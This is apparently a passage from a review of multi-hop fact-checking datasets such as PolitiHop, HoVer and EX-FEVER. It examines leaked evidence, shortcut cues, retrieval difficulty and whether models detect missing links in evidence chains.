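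PolitiHop also required each sentence in an evidence set to follow from the previous one, so the sets should not be loose collections of relevant facts. About 75% of its claims have evidence of more than one sentence. Even if one sentence were enough for half of those, 38% would still need more than one, which is over twice FEVER's 17%. The political claims therefore probably do need more evidence than FEVER's, though the difference is likely smaller than the published figures suggest.

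BERT did as well as Transformer-XH, which could mean that one sentence was often enough or that neither model could learn to combine sentences from so few examples. A direct test would be to delete one sentence at a time from each evidence set and ask people whether the rest still justified the verdict.

### Evidence from an article that already has the answer

A more serious objection is that a journalist had already checked every claim. In the article, the journalist has selected the relevant facts, put them in order and often stated what follows from them. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) require evidence to be sufficient to justify the verdict and not "leaked". Leaked evidence contains information that existed only after someone had verified the claim. None of the ten datasets of real misinformation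 they examined met both conditions. They rated the evidence in PolitiHop and LIAR-PLUS as sufficient but leaked.

One example is a claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might mean killing 500,000 sharks. Before anyone checked the claim, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted it by finding the false assumption behind it, that the vaccines used squalene, a substance from sharks. A system could find a text to match with the claim only after the fact-checkers had published their reports.

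Glockner and colleagues studied how fact-checkers had refuted 75 such claims. In 49 cases, or 65%, refuting the claim required knowing what it was based on. Only 20 could be refuted with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. The date argument in the coronavirus example belongs to the larger group, because an old video from the Philippines is irrelevant to conversions in China unless we know that the claim was based on that video. PolitiFact's article supplies that connection, so a model trained on PolitiHop doesn't have to find it.

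They measured the effect of leaked evidence on MultiFC, whose evidence comes from web searches. At least 69.7% of its 16,244 misinformation claims had leaked evidence. A BERT model trained on MultiFC's PolitiFact claims got 59.3% of verdicts right for claims with leaked evidence and 25.9% for claims where the researchers had detected none. Without seeing the claim, it still got 59.2% right on the leaked group. The two groups have different mixes of verdicts, but a further test on the same claims with and without leaked evidence confirmed that the leaked evidence made a difference.

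PolitiHop reduces the problem a little. According to the description of its data files, Ostrowski and colleagues left out the summary at the end of each article, where the journalist gives the verdict. But other sentences can still contain the conclusion, such as the one stating that Muslims are not immune.

How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is used for. PolitiHop is clearly too easy for predicting how well a system would check a new political claim, because a new claim comes without an article. It could still test whether a model can follow an argument across several sentences, since that doesn't depend on who collected the sentences. Leaked conclusions weaken that test only when they let the model skip the argument, and nobody has counted how often that happens.

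### Later tests on PolitiHop

Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Causal Walk*, found a surface cue in PolitiHop that would let a model predict a verdict without reasoning through the evidence. A stock sentence that begins "The post was flagged as part" appears 85 times in the training set, mostly with false claims, but the fact that someone flagged a post is not evidence about what the post claims.

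Their own network is designed to avoid such cues by building paths that start at the claim and move from one evidence sentence to the next. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the network combines the verdicts from the three most probable paths. It also adjusts each verdict by averaging over typical groups of evidence from the training data, so that the verdict depends less on what usually accompanies a label. The method assumes that hidden biases in the data don't affect the choice of path. That is doubtful, because the same verdicts are used to train the network to choose paths, and a stock sentence that predicts "false" could easily become part of one.

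On the PolitiHop test set, the network got 80.0% of verdicts right, and eight other systems got between 75.5% and 78.0%. Always answering "false" would get 75%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that used PolitiHop's evidence labels to guide the path, but it got only 78.0%, which again suggests that marked evidence does little to improve verdict accuracy.

They then used GPT-4 to build a symmetric version of PolitiHop from its true and false claims. For each original claim, GPT-4 wrote a similar one with evidence for the opposite verdict, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

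| Model | Original evidence, altered distractors | Symmetric set | Symmetric set, both claims with the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEAR | 89.5% | 51.2% | 50.9% |
| Causal Walk | 88.3% | 57.0% | 54.1% |

Without the half-true claims, about 88% of the test set is false, so the scores in the first column show that GEAR and Causal Walk were hardly better than a system that always answers "false". On the symmetric set, such a system would score 50%, and GEAR did little better. The low scores there may reflect a strong bias toward "false", a reliance on cues in the articles, or difficulty with GPT-4's writing style, so they don't prove that the models failed to combine evidence. They do show that accuracy on the original test set is a poor measure of that ability.

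Training on evidence chains from Wikipedia doesn't seem to transfer well to PolitiHop either. In *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (2023), a RoBERTa model trained on HoVer's claims and automatically altered versions of them got about 83% of verdicts right on HoVer but only 47% to 48% on PolitiHop. The change of topic and the different proportions of true and false claims could account for much of that drop.

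Researchers have also used the coronavirus claim to study whether generated explanations cite the right evidence. In an example from *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (2024), the explanation correctly argues that the footage is older than the outbreak. It cites the sentences on the Facebook and YouTube posts, and cites the YouTube sentence again for the conclusion that the timeline is inconsistent. The argument is complete, but it repeats the date of the outbreak without citing the sentence that gives it, so a reader who followed only the citations would miss evidence the argument needs.

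## How does HoVer build claims that need up to four documents, and does the extra length make reasoning harder?

To lengthen a claim that needed two Wikipedia articles, HoVer's annotators replaced a name in it with a description from a third article, and sometimes did the same again with a fourth. The extra length made the evidence much harder to find, but had little effect on how well a model judged the claims once it had the evidence.

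### From a question to a four-document claim

Jiang and colleagues started with about 12,000 questions and answers from HotpotQA, each drawing on two Wikipedia articles. Annotators combined each question and its answer into a statement without adding or omitting information. For example, they turned a question about the city where the band behind the album "Telos" formed, and its answer, Indianapolis, into the claim that "Telos" was an album by a band formed in Indianapolis. Alt and colleagues' example about New York City appears to be an altered version of this claim.

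Other researchers had shown that models could answer many HotpotQA questions from a single article. Jiang and colleagues therefore wanted longer claims whose wording is less helpful for search. The table shows how one claim about racing drivers grew. CART and NASCAR are American motor-racing organisations.

| Documents | Claim, shortened | How the look-ups depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a model that dates from 2006, in a NASCAR series. | None: a checker can look up the driver and the car separately |
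| 3 | The Ford Fusion dates from 2006. CART's 1997 Rookie of the Year drives it in a NASCAR series. | CART season → Carpentier → Ford Fusion |
| 4 | As above, but "the Ford Fusion" becomes "the model of car Trevor Bayne drives". | Bayne → Ford Fusion, and CART season → Carpentier → the same car |
| 4 | As with three documents, but the 1997 season becomes the one that ended with the 1997 Marlboro 500. | Marlboro 500 → CART season → Carpentier → Ford Fusion |
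| 4 | As with three documents, but "NASCAR" becomes the group that held an event at the Saugus Speedway. | Saugus Speedway → NASCAR, and CART season → Carpentier → the same group |

At each step, the new article had to link to the name that the annotator was replacing, and none of the existing articles could mention the new article's title. The longer claim normally had to include that title and leave out the old name. So when the old name was the title of a supporting article, a search could find the new article by name but could no longer find the old one that way. The three-document claim refers to the CART season but no longer names Carpentier. The four-document claim names Bayne but no longer names the Ford Fusion.

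Jiang and colleagues draw each claim as a graph, with a point for each article and a line for each hyperlink or comparison between two articles. The three-document claim is a chain with Carpentier's article in the middle. Connecting a fourth article to either end makes a longer chain, while connecting it to the middle article makes a star.

HoVer counts hops by document, so all three of the longest versions have four hops, but they need different reasoning. In the Marlboro 500 version, a checker has to identify the season, then the driver, then the car. In the other two, the checker can follow two shorter paths separately and compare where they end. The two-document version is only a conjunction, although some other two-document claims, such as the one about "Telos", are chains. The results by number of documents mix all these cases.

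### How claims became unsupported

Annotators and software then altered many of the claims. Annotators made claims more specific or more general, but could not replace the titles of supporting articles, so that the altered claim would need the same evidence. They also could not change locations, because turning "Manhattan" into "New York", for example, would require the outside fact that Manhattan is in New York.

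For other claims, Jiang and colleagues used BERT to suggest a replacement for a single word, because people tended to choose replacements from a small vocabulary. They also used software to swap names for others of the same type from unrelated articles. Annotators negated some two-document claims. Jiang and colleagues knew that "not" reveals the label in FEVER, so 60% of the negated claims they kept have no explicit negation word.

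This did not remove every cue. One original claim gives a director's other credits as *Showtime*, *Failure to Launch* and *Marmaduke*. An altered version replaces *Marmaduke* with Steve Jaggi, who is a person, and another replaces *Showtime* with the New York Times. A model could suspect that both altered claims are false without reading any evidence.

Each alteration also changes only one detail, however long the claim is. One turns the American director of *Shanghai Noon* into a Danish one. A model given the evidence can reject the altered claim by finding an American director there and no mention of a Danish one. Rejecting a four-document claim may therefore take no more reasoning than rejecting a two-document claim, whereas confirming a claim requires checking every part of it.

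### Why HoVer has only two labels

Five annotators used the supporting sentences to label each claim, except for the unaltered two-document claims, which were supported by construction. Jiang and colleagues kept claims on which at least three annotators agreed. They originally used FEVER's three labels, but annotators had trouble separating "refuted" from "not enough information".

Suppose a claim says that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence describes a film by the English director Christopher Nolan. The evidence doesn't refute the claim, because Bale could have starred in another film that year by an American director. When another annotator relabelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority. After Jiang and colleagues merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported", 90% matched.

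HoVer's merged label is more reliable, but it is less informative because a model gets the same credit for finding a contradiction as for noticing that a fact is missing.

The final dataset has 26,171 claims, with 18,171 for training and 4,000 each for development and testing. In the training set, 72% of two-document claims are supported, compared with 54% of three-document claims and 41% of four-document claims. A model could learn that claims needing more documents are more often unsupported. That pattern would not help it much on the development set, where about half the claims of each length are supported.

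### Finding the evidence

Jiang and colleagues first tried a keyword search, which ranks articles by the distinctive words and word pairs they share with the claim. The table shows the proportion of supported claims in the development set for which the top results included every necessary article.

| Results kept | Two documents | Three documents | Four documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
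| 10 | 53.4% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| 25 | 66.2% | 24.9% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |

Some decline is inevitable when a search has to find more articles. If it found each one independently, the 80.0% for two documents would mean that it found any given article about 89% of the time. At that rate, 100 results would include all the articles for 72% of three-document claims and 64% of four-document claims. The actual figures imply that it found any given article only 73% of the time for three-document claims and 63% for four-document claims. Individual articles were harder to find in the longer claims, as we would expect if the annotators had hidden the articles' names.

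Next, BERT selected up to five articles from the top 20 results. It returned exactly the right set for 34.0% of two-document claims, 5.8% of three-document claims and 1.0% of four-document claims. People who could search Wikipedia without a time limit found the right set for 85.0%, 82.4% and 65.8%. BERT could not select articles that the keyword search had missed. When the researchers made sure all the right articles were among its options, its results rose to 50.9%, 28.1% and 26.2%.

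### Judging claims with the evidence supplied

The results are very different when the task doesn't include search. These are verdict accuracies on the development set, except the last row, which comes from a sample of 100 claims.

| | Two documents | Three documents | Four documents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with gold evidence | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| BERT with the claim only | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
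| Points gained from evidence | 22.3 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| People with gold evidence | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% | 90.0% |

When claims needed four documents instead of two, the keyword search's success rate fell from 80% to 16%, but BERT's accuracy with gold evidence fell by only about one point. BERT was most accurate on three-document claims. Most of the added difficulty of longer claims was therefore in finding the evidence.

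Jiang and colleagues conclude that strong results on HoVer require many-hop reasoning. That conclusion is reasonable if many-hop reasoning includes reasoning during the search, since a system may have to read about the CART season before it can search for Carpentier. But their results don't show that longer claims were harder to judge.

Compared with the claim-only results, however, the evidence added 22 points for two-document claims but only 15 for four-document claims, so BERT may have made less use of it when there was more to combine. But the claim-only model may have done badly on two-document claims because it had learned from the training set that most of them are supported, which would exaggerate the gain from evidence for short claims. The human results also fall slightly with length, but the difference is about two claims in a sample of this size.

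Accuracy could also stay level because BERT wasn't following the chains. If it was only matching each phrase in the claim to a similar phrase in the evidence, a longer claim would require more matching but no harder inference.

### More correct verdicts, but not better evidence

Jiang and colleagues also tested BERT with the sentences their own search found. They trained one version of the verdict model on gold evidence and the other apparently on retrieved evidence.

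| Verdict model | Right verdict | HoVer score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on gold evidence | 67.6% | 14.9% |
| Trained on retrieved evidence | 73.7% | 14.5% |
| People | 88.0% | 81.0% |

The second model gave 244 more correct verdicts on the 4,000 claims, but its HoVer score was 16 claims lower. All of its advantage therefore came from claims for which it lacked a gold sentence from at least one necessary article, and such claims accounted for about 80% of its correct verdicts. Training on incomplete evidence had probably made it better at guessing from part of the evidence or from the wording of the claim.

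The first model had a HoVer score of 15.3% on the test set. Of the two systems, the one with the higher verdict accuracy did slightly worse on the full task.

### EX-FEVER and written explanations

A later dataset, *EX-FEVER* (2023), has 61,265 claims, of which 33,524 need two Wikipedia articles and 27,741 need three. Annotators wrote a supported claim from articles connected by hyperlinks, then changed it to make a refuted claim and one labelled "not enough information", so the three labels are almost equally common.

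One claim describes John Mayer as a singer whose debut EP was later re-released by a Sony-owned label. It names Mayer but not the EP, *Inside Wants Out*, or the label, Columbia Records. A checker can start at Mayer's page and follow the links from there.

Each EX-FEVER claim also has a written explanation, usually with one sentence per article, that gives only the facts needed for the verdict. For a refuted claim, the explanation identifies the incorrect detail in the claim. HoVer marks whole sentences as evidence, so a reader still has to work out which part of each sentence matters. Researchers could use EX-FEVER's explanations to check whether a system got the intermediate facts right as well as the verdict.

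The paper scores generated explanations with ROUGE, which counts only the words and phrases they share with the annotator's. GPT-3.5 with three examples to imitate scored 60.0, compared with 54.9 for a smaller model trained on the dataset. The researchers acknowledge that ROUGE penalises correct explanations that use different words. An explanation that copies most of the words but gets the crucial name wrong could also score highly.

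BERT predicted verdicts from the claim paired with either an automatic summary of the retrieved articles or the annotator's explanation.

| Text used in training | Text used in the test | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Summaries | 73.3% |
| Summaries | Annotators' explanations | 76.9% |
| Annotators' explanations | Annotators' explanations | 99.3% |

The researchers take the 99.3% as a sign that the explanations are of high quality, but the explanations often reveal the verdict. One ends by stating that an album came out on 21 November 1975, "not 21 December 1975", and another begins "There is no information showing that". A model can learn that these phrases mean "refuted" and "not enough information" without comparing any facts. As with the PolitiFact articles, someone has already drawn the conclusion, so the 99.3% does not measure how well BERT judges evidence.

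In another test, a model trained on HoVer judged EX-FEVER's claims, with "refuted" and "not enough information" merged into "not supported". It got 45.4% right when given summaries and 33.8% when given the annotators' explanations. Always answering "not supported" would get about 67%, and always "supported" about 33%. The model therefore probably labeled nearly every claim "supported" when given the explanations, perhaps because they repeat so much of the claim's wording.

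EX-FEVER restores the "not enough information" label, which HoVer merged with another label. For two-article claims, annotators always created claims with this label by writing something the articles don't address. For three-article claims, they did this about half the time, and otherwise kept the supported claim and removed one of its articles. As a result, only about 22% of the claims with this label have an evidence chain with a missing article.

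### Evidence in tables

FEVEROUS also makes evidence harder to combine by including tables. Of its 87,026 claims, about 28% need both sentences and table cells. One claim is that *Red Sundown* was based on a story by Lewis B. Patten, who often used certain pen names. A table on the film's page names Patten as the source, and a sentence on his own page lists the pen names. A cell often makes sense only with its row and column headings, so Aly and colleagues supply these as context. Their first system found all the evidence for 28% of claims, and for 18% of claims it also gave the right verdict.

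### Recent results on HoVer

Search on HoVer has improved a great deal since 2020. *MRR-FV* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compresses the claim and the evidence found so far into a short query, then uses that query to generate the next piece of evidence. Its evidence F1 was 82.4% for two documents, 83.6% for three and 81.2% for four, compared with 57.2%, 49.8% and 45.0% for Jiang and colleagues' search.

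A longer chain gives the system more chances to miss a sentence, so it may find complete evidence less often even if its F1 is similar across chain lengths.

*Reasoning Paths as Signals* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, describes a system that connects words across the claim and the evidence in a graph and updates the graph after each search. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2026) searches for each name in the claim, then uses a language model to condense the results and reconsider its low-confidence verdicts. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an eight-billion-parameter model to list facts from the evidence and the conclusions that depend on them.

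| System | Measure | Evidence | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jiang and colleagues | Accuracy | Gold | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| *MRR-FV* | Macro-F1 | Retrieved | 71.7% | 65.1% | 62.7% |
| *Reasoning Paths as Signals* | Accuracy | Retrieved | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* | Macro-F1 | Retrieved | 69.3% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Bu and colleagues | Accuracy | Described as retrieved | 73.4% | 63.2% | 60.9% |

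Three of the four recent systems scored 8 to 13 points lower on four-document claims than on two-document claims. None of them had gold evidence, so the decline could come from finding the evidence, judging the claim, or both. On three- and four-document claims, they also scored below the 67.7% and 63.6% that BERT reached in 2020 using the claim alone. This comparison mixes macro-F1 with accuracy, and the systems were trained differently, but scores this low are not evidence that a system is combining facts.

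The results in *Reasoning Paths as Signals* are almost level, and close to those of BERT with gold evidence. But when the researchers replaced the step-by-step search with a single search, accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 1.0 points. If the later articles were needed for the verdicts and could be found only through the earlier ones, we would expect a larger drop. Either the single search found most of the evidence, or many verdicts did not need all of it.

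Longer written reasoning did not reliably help either. When Bu and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter model to write out the dependencies without training it to, its accuracy on two-document claims fell from 57.5% to 47.2%. Their final method rewards a model for answering correctly, keeping its reasoning within a set length, and drawing few conclusions relative to the facts it lists. On EX-FEVER, a model trained this way got 82.7% of two-article claims and 75.0% of three-article claims right.

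Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectFact*, supplied gold evidence and still found mistakes in judgement. In one example, a claim mentions a 2017 American crime comedy. A system that replaces descriptions with names changed this to *War Dogs*, which came out in a different year. This removed the wrong date from the claim, so the system could no longer detect the error. Replacing descriptions with names is a natural way to follow a HoVer chain, and each additional description is another chance to make this mistake. The paper's own system rechecks such steps, and its overall macro-F1 on HoVer was 3.3% higher than the strongest baseline's.

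The strongest current models also do worse on long chains when they have to find the evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests models from six companies on questions that need two to five linked look-ups. In the easier of two conditions, all six answered every two-step question correctly, but GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 92.6% with three steps, 76.5% with four and 66.7% with five. The test used questions rather than claims, and there were only 21 to 51 results for each length.

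Some researchers now use HoVer only to test search. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) scores a system on whether the right articles are among the 100 passages it returns, not on its verdict. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) uses 1,000 three- and four-document claims to test retrieval, because one missed step can break the chain. The dataset suits this use well, since the clearest difficulty with longer claims has been finding the evidence.

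### Control or realism

The four main datasets differ in much more than the length of their chains.

| | FEVER | PolitiHop | HoVer | EX-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of claims | Annotators, from Wikipedia sentences | Public political claims checked by PolitiFact | HotpotQA questions, rewritten and extended | Annotators, from linked Wikipedia articles |
| Claims | 185,445 | 500 | 26,171 | 61,265 |
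| Evidence per claim | Usually one sentence | Usually several sentences from one article | Sentences from two to four articles | Two or three articles and an explanation |
| Meaning of "hop" | Usually a sentence or page, depending on the paper | A link between sentences, or a network layer | A supporting document | A supporting document |
| Labels | Supported, refuted, not enough information | True, half-true, false | Supported, not supported | Supported, refuted, not enough information |
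| Main score | FEVER score | Macro-F1, evidence F1 and joint score | HoVer score | Accuracy, and ROUGE for explanations |

Because HoVer's claims are synthetic, researchers can change one detail and leave the rest alone. They also know which articles each claim was meant to need, because annotators added them one at a time. HoVer's development set has more than 1,000 claims of each length, so the margin of error on an accuracy near 80% is at most about 2.5 points. PolitiHop's test set has only 200 claims, too few to establish whether exchanging information between sentences helped.

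HoVer would allow a better test than the published ones. Researchers could compare accuracy on the two-, three- and four-document versions of the same claim, such as those about the Ford Fusion. Because the topic and basic facts would stay the same, any change in accuracy would be easier to attribute to the extra links.

The disadvantage is that hardly anyone would make these claims. One claim begins "This director is known for his work on Miss Potter" and then describes an Academy Award without naming the director or the award. Jiang and colleagues themselves compare HoVer's claims to the logic puzzles in aptitude tests. Politicians usually want their audience to know whom they are talking about, so the ability to recover hidden names may be of little help to a system checking a speech.

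Checking a claim in a speech may also require knowing what the claim was based on, as Glockner and colleagues found for most of the misinformation they studied. HoVer doesn't test this, because annotators assembled its claims from Wikipedia facts.

Synthetic claims are still better for testing whether a model can combine facts, provided that researchers supply the gold evidence and measure how much the wording gives away the answer. PolitiHop's natural claims are closer to the ones fact-checkers deal with, but researchers would need natural claims without leaked evidence to predict how a system would perform in practice.

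## Do models notice when a link in the evidence is missing or altered?

Models often fail to detect a missing link, especially when the rest of the evidence still looks relevant. Their predictions change more reliably when a link is altered, but they also change when the alteration doesn't break the chain.

If a verdict depends on a chain of evidence, breaking one link should change it. Without the sentence that places the Rodney King riots in Los Angeles County, a checker should answer "not enough information". A model that still answers "supported" didn't need the missing sentence, but the remaining evidence may have been enough. Researchers therefore first have to make sure that every link is necessary, which work on question answering showed to be hard.

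### Questions that needed only one paragraph

HotpotQA, the source of HoVer's claims, gives a model ten paragraphs per question, two that it is supposed to need and eight distractors. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately and so can't combine them. It scored 67.1 on F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the best system they compared it with scored 69.8.

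One question asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Lomako forest protects. One paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and another gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without reading about the reserve. People can do this too, and their F1 fell only from 87.4 to 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two necessary paragraphs.

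The researchers then examined 100 questions in which one paragraph is supposed to lead to the other. Only 27 required combining the two paragraphs. Another 35 were answerable from one paragraph because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo example, and 26 because part of the question was redundant. Eight needed only one fact in the first place, and four had faulty answers.

Chen and Durrett (2019) found much the same in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, using a model that treats each sentence independently. They concluded that more than half of the questions in HotpotQA and in the older WikiHop dataset don't require multi-hop reasoning.

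Better distractors helped less than one might expect. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that led their model to wrong answers, its F1 fell to 46.8, but training on such paragraphs raised it to 60.1. With 500 paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, the model scored only 39.1. About half of that drop came from the search missing the necessary paragraphs, since adding them raised the score to 53.1.

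Trivedi and colleagues, who had measured disconnected reasoning in HotpotQA, built *MuSiQue* (2021) by combining single-step questions into longer ones. They joined two questions only if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second. One example is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" According to *ConRAG* (2026), which uses the dataset, MuSiQue includes a combination only if no step can be answered without the answer to the previous one. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including hard distractors.

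*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports that a single-hop BERT model's F1 was 8.7 points lower on its own dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, than on HotpotQA. This suggests that fewer of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions have a shortcut, but some of the difference could come from the questions being harder in other ways.

To build the WebDetective benchmark, *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) took simple Wikipedia questions, blocked the direct link to the answer and found the shortest other route through the hyperlinks. It kept a question only if a large Qwen model failed without evidence, succeeded with all of it, and failed again whenever any one piece was missing.

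About 450 questions passed these checks, but human reviewers then rejected more than half of them. In some, the evidence had little to do with the question, and in others it lacked a logical step. The checks had shown that each piece of evidence was what Tao and colleagues call behaviourally necessary for Qwen, which does not establish that the pieces form a sound argument.

Even an example in the paper has a gap in its evidence. The question is who Kane Cornes's father is, and the evidence is that Kane's brother is Chad, Chad's stepmother is Nicole, and Nicole's husband is Graham. All three facts matter, but together they only make it likely that Graham is Kane's father, because brothers can have different fathers.

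The models tested on WebDetective in 2025 rarely declined to answer when they lacked evidence. For 21% of the questions, GPT-5 had neither found nor remembered some of the necessary knowledge, yet its F1 for declining at the right times was only 8.9%. Doubao-1.6-Flash had the highest F1, 54.0%, but answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly.

### Removing a sentence or a phrase

Fact-checking datasets already have marked evidence, so researchers can remove part of it and see whether the verdict changes. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, did this for FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, a dataset based on factual edits to Wikipedia. Their software removed either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, so that the remaining text was still grammatical. These examples are from FEVER:

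| Claim | What the software can remove | Is the rest still enough? |
|---|---|---|
| *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. | Either the sentence naming Pink Floyd as the band or the one dating the band to 1965 | No |
| North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978. | The clause "which existed from 1945 to 1976" | No |
| Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. | The word "heavily" | No |
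| Efraim Diveroli received a sentence in federal prison. | The word "four" in "four years" | Yes |

The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each dataset with the gold evidence. They then removed part of the evidence from test claims that all three models had judged correctly. They sorted the results into three groups, depending on whether all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient, all three now treated it as insufficient, or the models disagreed. On HoVer, "not supported" was the only label that could indicate missing evidence. The researchers drew 1,000 cases from each group, and annotators judged whether the remaining evidence was enough. The annotators agreed well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.81).

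In 430 of the 1,000 cases where all three models found the evidence sufficient, the annotators did not. Most of these involved missing sentences.

| Evidence removed | Cases all three models called sufficient | Cases annotators called insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence, HoVer | 200 | 156 |
| Sentence, FEVER | 200 | 119 |
| Part of a sentence, HoVer | 200 | 55 |
| Part of a sentence, FEVER | 200 | 51 |
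| Part of a sentence, VitaminC | 200 | 49 |

When all three models classified the evidence as insufficient, the annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. However, a definite verdict from the models was a poor indication that the evidence was complete.

The researchers drew equal numbers from each group however common it was, so the figure of 430 does not measure how often models miss gaps. The numbers for sentences are also high partly because removing a sentence was more likely to leave a gap. Annotators found one in 543 of the 600 HoVer cases with a missing sentence, but in only 405 of the 600 with a missing phrase. Among the cases with a real gap, all three models missed 29% of those caused by a missing HoVer sentence and 14% of those caused by a missing phrase. For FEVER, the figures are 27% and 13%. In this sample, the models were about twice as likely to miss a gap caused by a missing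 sentence as one caused by a missing phrase.

This is a bad sign for multi-hop reasoning, since the evidence sentences in HoVer are usually links in a chain. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to reason across sentences, and that they may also be better at checking the kinds of detail found in phrases. The models detected missing dates most often, in 63% of cases, and missing adverbs least often, in 21%. The error in a false claim is often a date, and an adverb like "heavily" is easy to overlook.

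Memory and the wording of the claim explain some of the missed gaps. With no evidence at all, BERT classified 36% of HoVer claims as having enough information, RoBERTa 23% and ALBERT 14%. On FEVER and VitaminC, the figure was under 4% for every model. The models could recognise an empty evidence field on those two datasets, but they missed many gaps when some related text was left. For example, given only the release date of the album *Unison*, BERT answered "supported" to the FEVER claim that Atlantic Records originally released it.

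The models were also better at recognising wrong evidence than incomplete evidence. The researchers replaced each claim's evidence with another claim's, choosing the one that shared the most words. BERT correctly treated the replacement as insufficient for 82% of FEVER claims and 97% of HoVer claims.

To improve the models, Atanasova and colleagues trained them on altered copies of the training data. They removed part of the evidence and changed the label to "not enough information" (or "not supported" for HoVer) whenever two other models agreed that there was a gap. They also added an irrelevant sentence to evidence that was already complete and kept the verdict the same, so that the models would not learn to treat every change as a gap. BERT's macro-F1 for recognising whether evidence was sufficient rose from 58.2% to 75.0% on HoVer and from 59.5% to 67.2% on FEVER.

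The same training raised BERT's score on the ordinary HoVer test with gold evidence only from 80.8% to 81.9%. That test always supplies complete evidence, so it hardly distinguishes a model that notices gaps from one that doesn't. The extra training also didn't correct every error. One HoVer claim describes a theory developed by two named physicists and a man knighted in 1920. When the only evidence was a sentence about William Henry Bragg's knighthood, RoBERTa answered "supported" both before and after the training, although the sentence doesn't mention the theory.

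### How the training data define missing evidence

A model learns what "not enough information" means from the examples with that label, and dataset builders must choose the evidence in those examples. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) compared five ways of choosing it, using SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and research abstracts. They kept the supported and refuted claims comparable, changed only the evidence for "not enough information", and trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on each version.

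They then tested every model on 54 difficult examples in which the evidence is related to the claim but two annotators had confirmed that it doesn't settle it.

| Evidence in the "not enough information" training examples | F1 for this label on the same kind of evidence | Hard examples recognised | Hard examples wrongly called supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed placeholder instead of evidence | 100% | 0% | 87.0% |
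| Irrelevant sentences from predictable positions | 100% | 0% | 90.7% |
| Text about something else | 99.5% | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| Search results that share many words with the claim | 67.5% | 69.1% | 14.2% |
| Text from a cited paper that doesn't settle the claim | 57.8% | 67.9% | 7.4% |

The models with perfect scores on their own kind of evidence recognised none of the hard examples, while the two with the lowest scores recognised more than two thirds. A benchmark that used only placeholders would therefore have ranked these models in almost the reverse order. With 54 examples, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.6%, still far below 69%. The placeholder-trained model was confidently wrong, giving "not enough information" an average probability of 1.3%.

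Human checking doesn't guarantee that a set of examples is a fair test. Qiu and colleagues also had a second set of 114 human-checked examples, in which the insufficient evidence came from the same document as the real evidence. The DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT models trained on sentences from predictable positions correctly labelled the evidence as insufficient in all 114, after doing so in none or almost none of the first set.

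The length of the evidence probably explains the reversal. Judging by the published averages, the evidence for supported and refuted claims was about 265 tokens long, while the sentences from predictable positions came to about 22. A model could learn to label any claim with short evidence "not enough information". Evidence in the second set averaged 24 tokens, compared with 217 in the larger pool from which the 54 examples came. When RoBERTa and SciBERT received evidence that settled the claims in the second set, they gave the right verdict less than 1% of the time, so they had evidently not learned to tell sufficient from insufficient evidence.

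Training on a mixture of all five kinds worked best. DeBERTa then recognised 91.5% of the 54 hard examples, compared with 17.8% after training on a mixture of only the three easy kinds. But even with the best mixture, it did better on placeholders and unrelated text than on near misses, so its score still depended on how the researchers had built the examples.

The problem also affects models that start out well. Before any training on the task, Qwen2.5, a seven-billion-parameter language model, recognised 96.3% of the hard examples, partly because it overused the label, giving it to 45% of the test claims when 34% should have had it. After training with placeholders, it recognised 1.1%. After training on the full mixture, it recognised 85.6% and used the label about as often as it should.

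Qiu and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on HoVer, breaking the chain by deleting one supporting fact from the evidence. A model trained on placeholders recognised none of these broken chains, while one trained on broken chains recognised 75.6%. For the claim that Brett Herron's team plays in two rugby competitions, the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup, a model trained on placeholders gave "supported" a probability of 98.1% with one supporting fact missing.

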